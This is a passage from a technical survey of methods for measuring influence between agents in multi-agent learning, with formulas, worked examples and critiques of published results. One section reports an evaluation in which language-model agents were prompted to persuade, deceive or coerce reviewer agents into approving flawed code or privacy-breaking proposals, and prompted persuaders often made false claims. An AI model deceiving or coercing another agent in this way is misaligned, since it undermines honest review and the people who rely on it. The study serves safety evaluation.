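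They call the agent in training Alice and its partner Bob. Their measure, the Level of Influence (LoI), adapts an idea from *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), which asks how another action at one moment would have changed a second agent's action. Chen and colleagues swap policies instead of actions, and look at reward. LoI is the mutual information between Alice's total reward R and Bob's policy θ, given Alice's own policy φ:

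LoI = Σ_φ P(φ) · Σ_θ P(θ) · D( P(R | θ, φ) ‖ P(R | φ) )

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(p ‖ q) = Σ_r p(r) · log[ p(r) / q(r) ], which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. In this case, p is the distribution of Alice's reward with one particular Bob, and q is the distribution of her reward averaged over all the Bobs. Holding φ fixed prevents differences in Alice's own skill from affecting the result.

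Game A gives a small example. Let Alice be agent 2 and always play 1, so that Alice's reward is 4 when Bob plays 1 and 1 when Bob plays 0. Bob has two equally likely policies, and each game lasts one round:

| Bob's two policies | Alice's average reward with each | LoI |
|---|---|---|
| Always 0, or always 1 | 1 and 4 | 1 bit |
| Plays 1 in 25% of games, or in 75% | 1.75 and 3.25 | 0.19 bits |
| Always 1, or always 1 | 4 and 4 | 0 bits |

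In the middle row, Alice gets 4 in half of all games. The divergence for either Bob is 0.75 × log₂(0.75 / 0.5) + 0.25 × log₂(0.25 / 0.5), or about 0.19 bits. If the same two Bobs played 100 rounds per game, we could almost always tell from Alice's total reward which Bob was playing, and LoI would rise to nearly 1 bit.

LoI measures how well Alice's reward identifies the partner, which can differ from how much of her reward depends on the partner. If Bob's action were worth 0.03 to Alice instead of 3, the first row would still show 1 bit. It would also show 1 bit if one Bob always brought Alice a reward of 2 and the other brought 0 or 4 with equal probability, even though her expected return is the same with both. A higher LoI therefore doesn't guarantee a larger impact on Alice's expected reward, contrary to what Chen and colleagues write.

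Measuring only the reward also misses changes in behaviour that don't affect it. *The Trace Is the State* (2026), which studies teams of language-model agents, notes that if the only reward is for a right or wrong answer, the mutual information cannot exceed 1 bit, however strongly one agent's choice determines what the next one writes.

### How the algorithm estimates it

Nobody can list every policy Bob might have, so Chen and colleagues use policies saved during training:

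1. Train one Alice and five Bobs separately by self-play, in which an agent learns by playing against copies of itself. Each run lasts 5 million steps, and the program regularly saves the current policy as a checkpoint.
2. Take four late checkpoints from Alice's run and nine from each Bob's run, the earliest after only 200,000 steps. All checkpoints count equally.
3. Let each Alice play several games with each Bob, and draw a histogram of Alice's total rewards for every pair.
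4. For one Alice checkpoint and one of Bob's runs, average the nine histograms. Compute the divergence of each histogram from this average, and take the mean of the nine divergences.
5. Average the results over the four Alices and five Bob runs.

Because of the fourth step, the algorithm compares each Bob only with earlier and later versions of itself. In a game where Alice and Bob must choose the same colour, one of Bob's runs might settle on red from the start and another on blue. Neither Bob changes during its own run, so the algorithm returns zero for both, although Alice's reward depends entirely on which Bob she plays with. Pooling the checkpoints from all the runs before averaging would reveal the difference.

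Narrow histogram bars can also make chance differences look like influence, because there are so few games per pair (the paper gives both six and ten). If every game's reward fell into its own bar, the estimate would reach the maximum for nine partners, about 3.17 bits, even if Bob had no effect.

### The tests in Melting Pot

Chen and colleagues tested LoI in Melting Pot, DeepMind's collection of multi-agent environments. Two agents walk around a grid and gather two kinds of resource, each of which stands for one of two strategies. When one agent hits the other with a beam, both receive a payoff that depends on the mix of resources each is carrying. They then start again from new positions, and a game lasts 2,000 steps. The payoffs come from four classic games:

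- **Chicken:** an agent gets 5 for being tough with a partner who yields, but both get 0 if both are tough.
- **Pure Coordination:** both agents get 1 if their strategies match and 0 otherwise.
- **Prisoner's Dilemma:** both get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, but an agent gets 5 for defecting against a partner who cooperates.
- **Stag Hunt:** both get 4 if both choose the risky strategy, while the safe one pays 2 regardless.

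Each game had four maps: Small, Medium, Large, and one with obstacles. On every map, the researchers trained agents by self-play and by population-play, in which several policies train in parallel and serve as one another's partners. They then tested all of these agents with four unfamiliar partners. The gain from diversity is half the difference between the average reward after training with five populations and the average after self-play. Each cell below gives LoI first and then this gain:

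| Game | Small | Medium | Large | Obstacle | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 1.291; 1.41 | 1.364; 3.83 | 1.438; 4.93 | 1.227; 0.08 | 0.990 |
| Pure Coordination | 1.117; 1.80 | 1.071; 1.02 | 0.976; 0.91 | 0.976; 0.30 | 0.863 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 1.377; 7.05 | 1.385; 9.47 | 1.180; 3.79 | 1.100; 3.24 | 0.939 |
| Stag Hunt | 1.397; 5.17 | 1.431; 8.10 | 1.424; 5.23 | 1.063; 1.95 | 0.866 |

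In every game, the map with the highest LoI also had the largest gain. But each correlation uses only four points. If LoI and the gain were unrelated and normally distributed, a correlation of at least 0.863 would occur about 7% of the time, and one of at least 0.990 about 0.5% of the time. Agreement across all four games is better evidence than the result from any one game. Some of the rankings are uncertain, though. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, Small and Medium differ by 0.008, while the standard deviation of each estimate is 0.11.

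The researchers warn against comparing LoI between games. Small in Pure Coordination has a slightly higher LoI than Obstacle in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but its gain is a little over half as large.

They also used LoI to divide a training budget of 120 million steps among the four maps. An even split gives each map 30 million, enough for three populations. The LoI-guided split gave 50 million to the map with the highest LoI and 10 million to the obstacle map. An earlier version of the paper, *Quantifying Agent Interaction in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Cost-efficient Generalization* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023), reports that the guided split did significantly better in three games but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma (p = 0.22).

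This advantage may come partly from how Chen and colleagues averaged the results. The tests appear to pool all trained policies, so a map with five populations counts five times as much as a map with self-play alone. We can instead compare the average rewards from the first experiment, counting every map equally and expressing rewards as a percentage of what self-play earned. The guided split then wins by 1.9 points in Pure Coordination and 0.2 in Stag Hunt, but loses by 0.9 in Chicken and about 2.5 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Estimating LoI also took 30 million steps on top of the budget. Chen and colleagues found that using one Bob run instead of five cut this to 10 million and guided the split about as well, although the estimates varied more.

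### When both agents earn the same

Pure Coordination is the only one of the four games in which both agents always receive the same reward. LoI still identified Small as the map where diverse partners helped most. Training with five populations raised the reward by 18% on Small and by only 3% on Obstacle. Large and Obstacle had the same LoI, although the gain on Large was three times as big. The correlation was the lowest of the four games, but only slightly below Stag Hunt's.

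A shared reward doesn't make LoI zero, because Bob's policy still changes the total that both agents receive. Since this total is also Bob's own reward, the same number describes both Bob's influence on Alice and Bob's effect on its own return. We can't use it to determine how much of the result to credit to Bob.

LoI doesn't measure coordination either. Suppose Bob carries only red resources or only blue ones, with equal probability, and consider three versions of Alice:

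| Alice's policy | Reward with red Bob | Reward with blue Bob | LoI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries only red | 1 | 0 | 1 bit |
| Carries half red and half blue | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 bits |
| Watches Bob and collects the same colour | 1 | 1 | 0 bits |

The Alice that matches Bob perfectly gets the same LoI as the one that ignores Bob and settles for half the reward.

### Changing an agent's policy with a prompt

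Researchers can change a language-model agent's whole policy by changing its instructions. *Inter-Agent Influence* did this with three kinds of influencing prompt, which contained instructions to persuade, deceive, or coerce by threatening and imposing penalties. The baseline runs had no such prompt.

In three of the five environments, the second agent reviewed a request that it had good reason to reject: a proposal that broke privacy rules, code with a security flaw, or a report that departed from its registered research plan. In the fourth, two agents negotiated a meeting time. In the fifth, two research agents worked side by side, and the first tried to steer the second in an unproductive direction. The first four environments paired six influencing models with three target models. Each pair ran each scenario 100 times with each kind of prompt and 100 times without one.

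The study reports two effects. The effect of assignment compares all runs that had the influencing prompt with all runs that did not. The effect among attempts keeps only those prompted runs in which the agent tried the assigned kind of influence and broke none of its other instructions, and compares them with baseline runs in which it tried none. In each cell below, the effect of assignment comes first:

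| Outcome | Persuasion | Deception | Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval in privacy review (percentage points) | +16.2; +14.1 | +36.9; +44.1 | −0.7; +0.5 |
| Approval in code review (percentage points) | +27.4; +27.6 | +31.4; +35.4 | +13.9; +30.2 |
| Approval in methodology review (percentage points) | +10.4; +7.5 | +13.6; +12.1 | +8.6; +30.6 |
| Negotiation score (0 to 1) | 0.00; +0.02 | +0.29; +0.28 | +0.04; −0.06 |

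In the research environment, which tested only persuasion, assigning the prompt raised the share of runs in which the second agent changed direction by 21.4 percentage points. A language model judged whether the direction had changed.

The zero for persuasion in the negotiation is misleading because gains and losses cancelled in the average. The influencing agent scored 1 for its preferred time, 0.5 for an acceptable one, and 0 for a costly one or no deal. With the persuasion prompt, it got its preferred time in 36.3% of runs, against 2.7% without it, but another 34.9% ended with no deal. A measure like LoI, which compares whole distributions of reward, would detect this change.

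### What randomisation protects

The experimenters decide which runs get the influencing prompt, so the two groups start out alike except for chance differences. Runs selected because they contain an attempt at influence may differ from the baseline runs in other ways.

Suppose half the reviewers are lenient and approve 40% of requests, while the other half approve none. Threats have no effect on anyone, but the influencing agent threatens only the lenient reviewers. Approval is then 40% in runs with a threat and 20% in the baseline, which looks like an effect of 20 percentage points. Comparing all runs with the prompt to all runs without it gives 20% in both groups, which correctly shows no effect.

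In the three review environments, the effect among attempts is calculated from 37% of the persuasion runs, 58% of the deception runs, 20% of the coercion runs and 91% of the baseline runs. The coercion sample is especially skewed because the Claude models almost never made threats. The excluded prompted runs also differed from baseline runs. Reviewers approved 28.2% of requests in the excluded persuasion runs, compared with 7.7% in the baseline.

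*Inter-Agent Influence* estimates the effect of an attempt without this selection by dividing the effect of assignment by the prompt's effect on the rate of attempts. Across the three review environments, the coercion prompt raised approval by 5.9 points and the share of runs with a threat by 61.6 points, which gives an effect of about 9.5 points per attempt. The comparison among attempts gives 13.1 points on the same data. For persuasion, the two methods give similar estimates, 20.4 and 18.0 points, because the prompt almost always led to an attempt.

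The division is valid only if the prompt affects the reviewer solely through the attempt, and the study found signs that the prompt also affects the reviewer in other ways. Even when the influencing agent made no threat, approval in the coercion runs was about 6 points above the baseline. Allowing for this lowers the estimated effect of coercion from 9.5 points to about 6.

A difference in run length also affects the randomised comparison. A baseline run ended at the reviewer's first decision, whereas a run with the influencing prompt continued after a rejection, for up to four messages from each agent. A reviewer that ignored everything it read and approved at random 10% of the time would approve 10% of the baseline requests, but with four chances it would approve 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The study acknowledges that both of its measures include the effect of these extra opportunities. Randomisation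 ensures that the difference between the groups comes from how the experimenters treated them, but it can't separate the effect of the prompt from the effect of the extra opportunities.

### The answer depends on the alternatives

The result describes a difference between the alternatives the researchers chose, whether those are saved policies or prompts. In the first row of the game A example, LoI falls from 1 bit to 0.08 bits if 99% of Bobs always play 1, and to zero if the sample includes only those Bobs, although the rules of the game are the same. A clear difference between two policies shows that influence exists, but finding no difference among a few policies doesn't rule it out.

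Chen and colleagues say that the Bobs should ideally resemble the partners Alice will eventually meet, but during training nobody knows who those will be. Checkpoints are a substitute that is easy to obtain. They range from nearly untrained to skilled, so a high LoI may mostly reflect how much a partner's competence matters. Partners that are equally skilled but follow different conventions may be missing from the sample, and the researchers acknowledge that neither self-play nor population-play guarantees enough variety. Another option is to remove an agent altogether, which researchers do to measure its contribution.

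A prompt specifies the new policy less precisely than a checkpoint does, because the model can carry out the same instructions in different ways. The persuasion prompt in *Inter-Agent Influence* forbade fabrication, but 57% of the persuasion runs in the review environments contained a false claim, compared with 3.5% of baseline runs. The estimate is therefore the effect of telling an agent to persuade, which may differ from the effect of honest persuasion. The effect also depends on the partner. In the privacy review, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro the persuasion prompt raised approval by 44.7 points when Gemma 4 was the reviewer, but lowered it by 9 points when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was.

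The comparison prompt matters just as much. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and a language model changed its answer in 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing one sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, so the 14.9% figure alone doesn't show a gender effect. When they reanalysed an earlier study of patient gender and writing style with paraphrases as the baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same method still found a clear gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies.

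*Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?* (2026) shows how much the choice of comparison can change a conclusion about agents. The study pressured language-model agents to change their audit judgments, and tested whether adding a career inducement made them yield more. In all twelve settings, the agents yielded less with the inducement than with the basic message. The reduction was significant in ten settings compared with the basic message, and in seven compared with a message of the same length and form but no relevant content. It was significant in only four compared with the study's first filler message, which said that a partner had reviewed the file and found the papers in order. That message made the agents yield less even without an inducement. Both versions of the inducement also praised the agent, and praise may reduce yielding by itself.

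## Measuring influence on another agent's actions and future states

Return-based measures miss influence like agent 1's in the modified version of game B, where agent 2 copied agent 1 but always earned 1. To detect such influence, researchers look at the other agent's actions or the states it reaches.

### The social influence reward

Later methods build on a training bonus that Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues proposed in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*. To encourage agents to coordinate without letting them see one another's rewards, they gave each agent extra reward for changing what the others did.

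Suppose agent 1 acts first and agent 2 sees its action before choosing. Agent 2's action probabilities are p(a2 | a1, s). To find how agent 2 would act on average if agent 1's action were unknown, go through all the actions agent 1 could have taken and weight each by its probability:

p(a2 | s) = Σ_(a1) p(a1 | s) · p(a2 | a1, s)

The influence of the action that agent 1 really took is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions:

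influence(a1) = D( p(a2 | a1, s) ‖ p(a2 | s) )

If there are several other agents, agent 1's bonus is the sum of its influence on each of them. During training, agent 1 receives a weighted sum of this bonus and its ordinary reward.

For example, suppose agent 1 goes 25% of the time and waits otherwise. Agent 2 goes 90% of the time after agent 1 goes and 10% of the time after agent 1 waits, so agent 2 goes 30% of the time overall.

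- If agent 1 goes: 0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.3) + 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.7) ≈ 1.15 bits
- If agent 1 waits: 0.1 · log₂(0.1 / 0.3) + 0.9 · log₂(0.9 / 0.7) ≈ 0.17 bits

Going earns the larger bonus because it moves agent 2 further from its average behaviour. The average bonus, weighted by how often agent 1 chooses each action, is 0.25 × 1.15 + 0.75 × 0.17, or about 0.41 bits.

This average is the mutual information between the two actions in that state. To see why, replace the joint probability p(a1, a2 | s) in the formula for mutual information with p(a1 | s) · p(a2 | a1, s). Inside the logarithm, p(a1 | s) cancels:

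I(A1; A2 | s) = Σ_(a1) p(a1 | s) · Σ_(a2) p(a2 | a1, s) · log [ p(a2 | a1, s) / p(a2 | s) ]

The inner sum is influence(a1). Jaques and colleagues train agent 1 on the separate values so that it can learn which of its actions had an effect.

The state s must contain everything else that agent 2 responds to, including its memory. Otherwise a common cause, like the shared coin in the first section, could look like influence. In the first version of the method, the training program feeds each alternative action into agent 2's own policy network. In a later version, each agent learns to predict the others' next actions from what it sees. Agent 1's action depends only on its observations, its memory and chance. Once the predictor holds the first two fixed, only chance varies agent 1's action, so a common cause can't explain the link to agent 2's response. The predictions still have to be accurate,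 so Jaques and colleagues give the bonus only when the other agent is in view.

### Cleanup and Harvest

The two main tests were games in which each of five agents received a reward of 1 for every apple it collected itself. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, and an agent cannot pick apples while cleaning. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and stop growing back if the agents pick them too quickly. Because the rewards were individual, each agent was tempted to leave the cleaning in Cleanup and the restraint in Harvest to the others.

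The table gives the total reward of all five agents at the end of training. The second row is for an earlier method from Hughes and colleagues, which penalizes an agent when its reward differs too much from the group's.

| Training method | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary learning | 89 | 485 |
| Penalty for unequal rewards | 275 | 750 |
| Influence bonus for actions | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence bonus for messages | 166 | 951 |
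| Influence bonus from learned predictions | 392 | 588 |

Every version of the bonus beat ordinary learning, but none beat the earlier method in both games. The version with learned predictions was the best of the three in Cleanup and the worst in Harvest.

These results come from the best settings in a random search, with five runs per setting. In Harvest, the researchers discarded runs in which one agent never learned to collect apples, because its failure left more apples for the others and raised the total. The best settings for the action bonus also replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In Harvest, the bonus was the logarithm of p(a2 | a1, s) / p(a2 | s) for the action agent 2 actually took, which still averages to mutual information. In Cleanup, the bonus was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which does not average to mutual information, and the agents being influenced also received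 a bonus. The proof above therefore doesn't cover the 190 in the table.

Videos of the trained agents suggest how the bonus helped. In one Cleanup run, the agent with the bonus walked only when heading for an apple, so other agents that could not see the apples could tell from its movements whether any had grown.

In a simpler test, one agent could open a box in which another was trapped. After training, ordinary agents never opened the box, while an agent with the influence bonus opened it in 88% of episodes. The bonus was highest at the moment of release. But the formula doesn't distinguish helpful from harmful influence, so shutting a free agent in a box could also earn a bonus. Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that influence can be uncooperative and that the result may depend on the task.

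### Perfect coordination, zero mutual information

Mutual information is also a difference between two uncertainties:

I(A1; A2 | s) = H(A2 | s) − H(A2 | A1, s)

Here H is entropy, the standard measure of uncertainty in bits. In the example of going and waiting, agent 2's action has an entropy of 0.88 bits before we know agent 1's action and 0.47 bits afterwards. The difference is the 0.41 bits calculated above. Agent 1's average score can never exceed the initial uncertainty of 0.88 bits.

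The two drivers who always keep to the right coordinate perfectly, but the mutual information between their actions is zero because there is no uncertainty about what either will do. It is also zero if both follow a traffic light, because the state then determines both actions. Zero is correct for influence, but it does not mean the drivers are uncoordinated. Jaques and colleagues encourage that misreading when they argue that maximizing mutual information makes behaviour more coordinated, and that influence is arguably necessary for coordination.

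The score also can't exceed the uncertainty about agent 1's action, so it can be low even when agent 1 has real influence. Suppose agent 1 learns to go 99% of the time, while agent 2 responds to each action as before. The influence of going falls from 1.15 bits to 0.0005 bits, and the average falls from 0.41 bits to 0.025 bits. As with the Reciprocators, the bonus can shrink as an agent becomes reliable, and an agent can keep its bonus by staying unpredictable.

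Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, trained pairs of agents on the Battle of the Sexes, in which both want to attend the same event but prefer different ones. If their choices match, one agent gets 2 and the other 1; otherwise both get nothing. The agents could exchange messages without penalty before choosing. They settled on a fixed convention and reached an average reward of 1.5, the most a pair can average, while the mutual information between an agent's messages and its own actions was zero. Because the payoffs never changed, each agent could adapt to what the other always did.

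### Messages that carry information but change nothing

Lowe and colleagues drew new random payoffs in every round so that the agents had something to communicate about. Each agent saw both agents' payoffs and could send a message before acting. The researchers distinguish positive signalling, where a message depends on what the sender sees or does, from positive listening, where a message changes the receiver's behaviour.

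The messages now carried information about the sender's next action. The researchers then repeated the training but replaced every message with a random one before it reached the receiver. They also trained agents that used separate neural networks for messages and actions. The table shows the mutual information between an agent's own message and its next action:

| | 2 actions | 4 actions | 8 actions |
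|---|---|---|---|
| Messages delivered normally | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
| Random messages delivered instead | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Separate networks | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

The agents' messages were just as informative when nobody could receive them. Replacing the messages with random ones also left reward almost the same. In games with two actions, agents averaged 1.43 with normal delivery and 1.42 with random messages. The information was a by-product of the network's design, in which messages and actions came from the same internal layer. That layer had learned to separate situations by the best action, so the messages did too. Receivers had little use for the messages because they could already predict the sender's action from the payoffs.

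To test whether an agent listens, Lowe and colleagues intervene to change a message and calculate how the receiver's action probabilities change. They call the result the causal influence of communication. In their figures, a message with no effect gets the minimum score, which is the natural logarithm of the number of possible messages, or 1.386 for the four messages in the two-action games. The average score in those games was 1.408, and 89.3% of the games were within 2% of the minimum. In games with eight actions, that share was 99.9%.

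The survey *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) presents a high value of this measure as both necessary and sufficient evidence of listening. That is true only of immediate responses. If a receiver remembers a message and acts on it two steps later, the one-step score is zero. Lowe and colleagues suggest tracking the receiver for longer in more complex environments.

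Jaques and colleagues also give their message bonus only for messages that affect the listener, so an informative message with no effect earns no bonus. They train the listener's actions on the ordinary reward alone, and expect the listener to respond only to messages that help it. Across 100 combinations of settings and random seeds, agents that others influenced more tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. This fits their expectation, but agents that had learned better might both respond more to others and earn more reward.

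Pooling different situations can also hide listening. Suppose agent 1 always announces its action truthfully. In half of all games agent 2 does best by matching that action, and in the other half by doing the opposite. Within each game, the message determines agent 2's action, so the mutual information between message and action is 1 bit. Across all games, each message precedes each action equally often, so the mutual information is zero.

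### From the next action to the next few states

One response is to calculate influence separately in each situation. *Situation-Dependent Causal Influence-Based Cooperative Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Du, Ye and colleagues, turns such a measure into a bonus for cooperative teams. The method, SCIC, uses intervention to estimate how one agent's action affects another over a single step. EITI, which also measures influence on the next state, is likewise limited to one step.

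Some useful influence takes longer to appear. *MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) gives two examples from a game where agents hunt prey together. In one, an agent gives way to a teammate, which brings neither of them closer to the prey at first but later helps the teammate reach a better position for the capture. In the other, an agent interferes with its teammate's route and the team loses a good chance. A one-step measure can miss the first effect, and a bonus for the size of an effect would reward the second.

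Their method deals with the delay by predicting several steps ahead:

1. **Branches.** Take the current state and everyone's actions. Keep the real action of agent i in one branch, the factual one. In 64 counterfactual branches, replace it with other actions that agent i could have taken. The teammates' current actions are the same in every branch.
2. **Prediction.** Use a neural network, the forward model, to predict the next state in each branch. It learns from real transitions during training. After the first step, all agents in a branch follow their current policies, so the teammates can react to what has changed.
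3. **Comparison.** After each of three predicted steps, calculate how far each teammate's state in the factual branch is from its state in each counterfactual branch. The state includes features such as position, speed or health, which the program puts on a common scale.
4. **Averaging.** Average these distances over the branches, teammates and steps. The result is agent i's action effect score.
5. **Gating.** Multiply the score by a number between 0 and 1 that rises with the team's advantage, and add a small multiple of the product to agent i's reward.

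In a small example, agent a stands in a doorway and agent b, two steps away from it, walks forward whenever the way is clear. If a steps aside and stays there, b's position after one, two and three steps is 1, 2 and 3. If a stays in the doorway, b's position is 1, 1 and 1. With only one alternative action, and with position as the only feature, the distances between the two cases are 0, 1 and 2, so the score is 1. A score based on only the first step would be 0.

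The score is also 1 if agent a actually stays in the doorway and the alternative is to step aside. Helping and blocking produce the same distances, and only the gate can tell them apart.

### How the gate works

The team's advantage at time t compares what happened with what the team could expect:

advantage = r_t + γ · V(s_(t+1)) − V(s_t)

V is the learned estimate of the team's return from a state, based only on the task's own reward. The program subtracts the recent average advantage from each step's advantage, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the function 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A step one standard deviation better than average keeps 73% of its bonus, an average step keeps 50%, and a step one standard deviation worse keeps 27%. The gate favours helpful influence but still rewards harmful influence to some extent, and an advantage of zero has no special significance. For a delayed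 effect such as giving way, the gate also relies on V having learned that the new state is promising.

All agents share one gate, so agent a can receive a bonus for blocking b if c catches the prey at the same moment. Yu and colleagues tried a separate gate for each agent, which compared the estimated team value of the agent's actual action with that of its alternatives. In the hunting task, separate gates gave a return of 55.9, against 57.6 with the shared gate and 47.3 with none, and their results varied more between runs. The researchers therefore kept the shared gate, although it doesn't identify which agent caused the improvement.

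The influence score avoids one problem of mutual information. An agent that always steps aside for its teammate can get a high score, because the alternatives don't depend on how often agent i chooses them. Drivers who keep to the right without reacting to each other would still get zero.

### Results and the cost of a bad forward model

Yu and colleagues tested the method on teams with a shared reward, in three tasks with simple moving particles and in six StarCraft battles. They ran each method with five random seeds. The StarCraft figures are average win rates.

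| | No bonus | SCIC | MAGIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predator Prey, return | 34.1 | 45.4 | 57.6 |
| Cooperative Navigation, return | −24.5 | −22.8 | −18.8 |
| Cooperative Competitive, return | −2.3 | −1.1 | −0.7 |
| StarCraft, win rate (%) | 73.3 | 78.1 | 86.0 |

The reported gains over SCIC average 26.9% in the particle tasks and 10.1% (7.9 percentage points) in StarCraft. The particle figure is the average of gains of 26.9%, 17.5% and 36.4%. The 36.4% gain is an improvement of only 0.4 on a score close to zero, so Predator Prey is better evidence of a substantial gain.

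Removing parts of the method shows that looking further ahead mattered more than the gate:

| Version | Predator Prey, return | Three StarCraft maps, win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Three steps, with gate | 57.6 | 88.8 |
| Three steps, no gate | 47.3 | 84.4 |
| One step, with gate | 41.8 | 82.5 |
| No bonus | 34.1 | 75.6 |

Predictions become less reliable the further ahead they go. The researchers checked how well the forward model separated actions with large true effects from actions with small ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

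| Steps ahead | Separation of large and small effects | Win rate on three maps (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 82.5 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 86.1 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 88.8 |
| 5 | 0.82 | 86.3 |
| 8 | 0.58 | 74.7 |
| 10 | 0.49 | 68.2 |

At eight or ten steps, the agents did worse than with no bonus. Deliberately corrupting the model had a similar effect. On one StarCraft map, heavy corruption lowered the separation from 0.91 to 0.55 and the win rate from 95.6% to 82.4%, while agents without a bonus won 90.5%. Training the forward model a quarter as much lowered the win rate to 86.8%, also below 90.5%.

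The gate limits such damage because it depends on the task's reward and can suppress part of a bonus even when the influence estimate is meaningless. When the researchers added strong random noise to the movements in Predator Prey, the separation fell to 0.54. Agents scored 14.2 with an ungated bonus, 22.8 with a gated bonus and 21.4 with no bonus.

### Weighting influence by what it prompts

A shared gate depends only on whether the whole team is doing better than expected. In *CARGO*, Teng, Li and Huang (2026) look instead at the particular action that an agent prompted. They train automated cars to merge from a ramp onto a motorway among simulated human drivers. Each car has its own reward, and the aim is to maximize the sum of these rewards.

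For car k's influence on car j, they first calculate

F = log [ p(j's next action | k's action) / average of that probability over all k's actions ]

F is positive if k's action made j's next action more likely and negative if it made it less likely. U is the team's expected return after j's action minus the average expected return over the actions j might have chosen. Car k's bonus is the sum of F · U over the other cars, with each term weighted by the method's confidence that k influences j.

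Suppose car k brakes and car j then changes lane. If the probability of that lane change is 80% after k brakes and 40% on average over k's possible actions, F is ln 2, or 0.69. With full confidence in the link, k's bonus is 1.39 if the lane change is worth 2 to the team, and −1.39 if it is worth −2. Car k also gets a positive bonus for making a harmful action less likely, because F and the action's value to the team are then both negative. The bonus in *MAGIC*, by contrast, can shrink but never becomes a penalty.

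The average in F gives all of k's actions equal weight, so being predictable does not lower k's measured influence. In the earlier example, going and waiting would each have an average influence of 0.53 bits, however often agent 1 chose them. But equal weighting requires the model to predict responses to actions that may be rare in its training data.

Teng and colleagues compared the two parts of the bonus in medium traffic. The rest of their method, including its safety constraints, stayed in place:

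| Bonus | All ramp cars merge without a crash (%) | Crashes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.33 | 9.67 |
| Influence only | 34.67 | 12.33 |
| Team value only | 16.67 | 17.67 |
| Influence × team value | 50.67 | 2.67 |

Rewarding influence alone appears to have worked worse than giving no bonus, as we would expect if some influence is harmful. But with three training runs for each version, that difference of 6.7 points could be chance. The advantage of the combined bonus over influence alone is larger and clearer. The full method builds on a standard training algorithm that has neither the bonus nor the safety constraints. Compared with that algorithm, it raised the success rate only from 48.33% to 50.67%, but cut crashes from 13.33% to 2.67%.

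The bonus covers only k's influence on j's next action. U includes the later consequences of that action, but if j's next action would have been the same anyway, k gets no bonus. In the doorway example, b first steps forward whether or not a steps aside, so a would receive no bonus for giving way at that point.

### What a higher score proves

If agents score higher with an influence bonus, that bonus, at that weight, helped them learn the task. The score alone doesn't show that the bonus measured influence correctly or that influence caused the improvement, since a bonus might also help by making agents explore more. Lowe and colleagues make a similar point about communication. One algorithm may score higher than another because its agents choose better actions, even if they communicate no better.

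Bonuses that don't measure influence can also raise scores. The penalty for unequal rewards raised them in both Cleanup and Harvest. When Jaques and colleagues instead gave each agent a share of the others' rewards, the total reward also rose in both games.

The same influence bonus can help in one environment and hurt in another. In tests by Yu and colleagues, SCIC raised the average StarCraft win rate from 73.3% to 78.1%. In medium traffic, Teng and colleagues found a success rate of 20% with SCIC, compared with 48.33% for the standard algorithm without it. We can't conclude from this reversal that SCIC measured influence less accurately in traffic, because influence can be harmful even when it is measured accurately.

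Even within one method, a team can score higher when the measure of influence is less accurate. Yu and colleagues delayed the reward by 12 steps on one StarCraft map. With a three-step lookahead, the forward model separated large effects from small ones well (0.82), and the team won 26.5% of battles. With an eight-step lookahead, the separation was close to chance (0.55), but the team won 39.5%.

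A bonus can also change which policy is best. Yu and colleagues prove that the best policy for the task remains the best with the bonus if its task return exceeds every other policy's by more than the largest total bonus the agents could collect. By their formula, that total is 25 with five agents and the settings for the particle tasks. The condition is unlikely to hold, because 25 is large compared with a return of 57.6 in Predator Prey, and slightly different policies usually have slightly different returns.

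To test the measure, researchers need cases where they know the true influence. The separation scores in *MAGIC* are one such test, since they compare predicted effects with real ones. Teng and colleagues built another with three cars, A, B and C. B sometimes copied A's previous action and C sometimes copied B's, but there was no other direct influence between the cars. All three also followed a hidden preference 60% of the time, which made their actions correlated.

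When each copying car had a 20% chance of copying, the method found both true links and selected each false link at most 1% of the time. When the chance was 10%, it found the two true links 95% and 91% of the time, but it also falsely reported direct influence from A to C in 68% of cases and from C to B in 57%. A version that did not account for a possible hidden common cause often selected all four false links.

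## Detecting influence and coordination from recorded behaviour

The measures described so far need learned action values, access to the agents' policies, or the ability to change an action or a prompt. An analyst who has only the logs of a finished run, or a video of another team's robots, has none of these and must rely on prediction alone. If agent 1 influences agent 2, agent 1's past may help predict what agent 2 does next, and transfer entropy measures how much it helps. Agent 2's past may also contain information about agent 1, which convergent cross mapping looks for.

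### Transfer entropy

Schreiber (2000), in *Measuring Information Transfer*, defined transfer entropy as the amount by which one process's past improves the prediction of another's next step, beyond what the other's own past already provides. The simplest version, which *Applications of Entropy in Data Analysis and Machine Learning* (2025) sets out, looks back only one step:

T(1→2) = H(next a2 | last a2) − H(next a2 | last a2, last a1)

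Here H is the uncertainty left about agent 2's next action once we know the actions after the bar. The difference is a conditional mutual information, but it is directional because T(1→2) and T(2→1) can differ.

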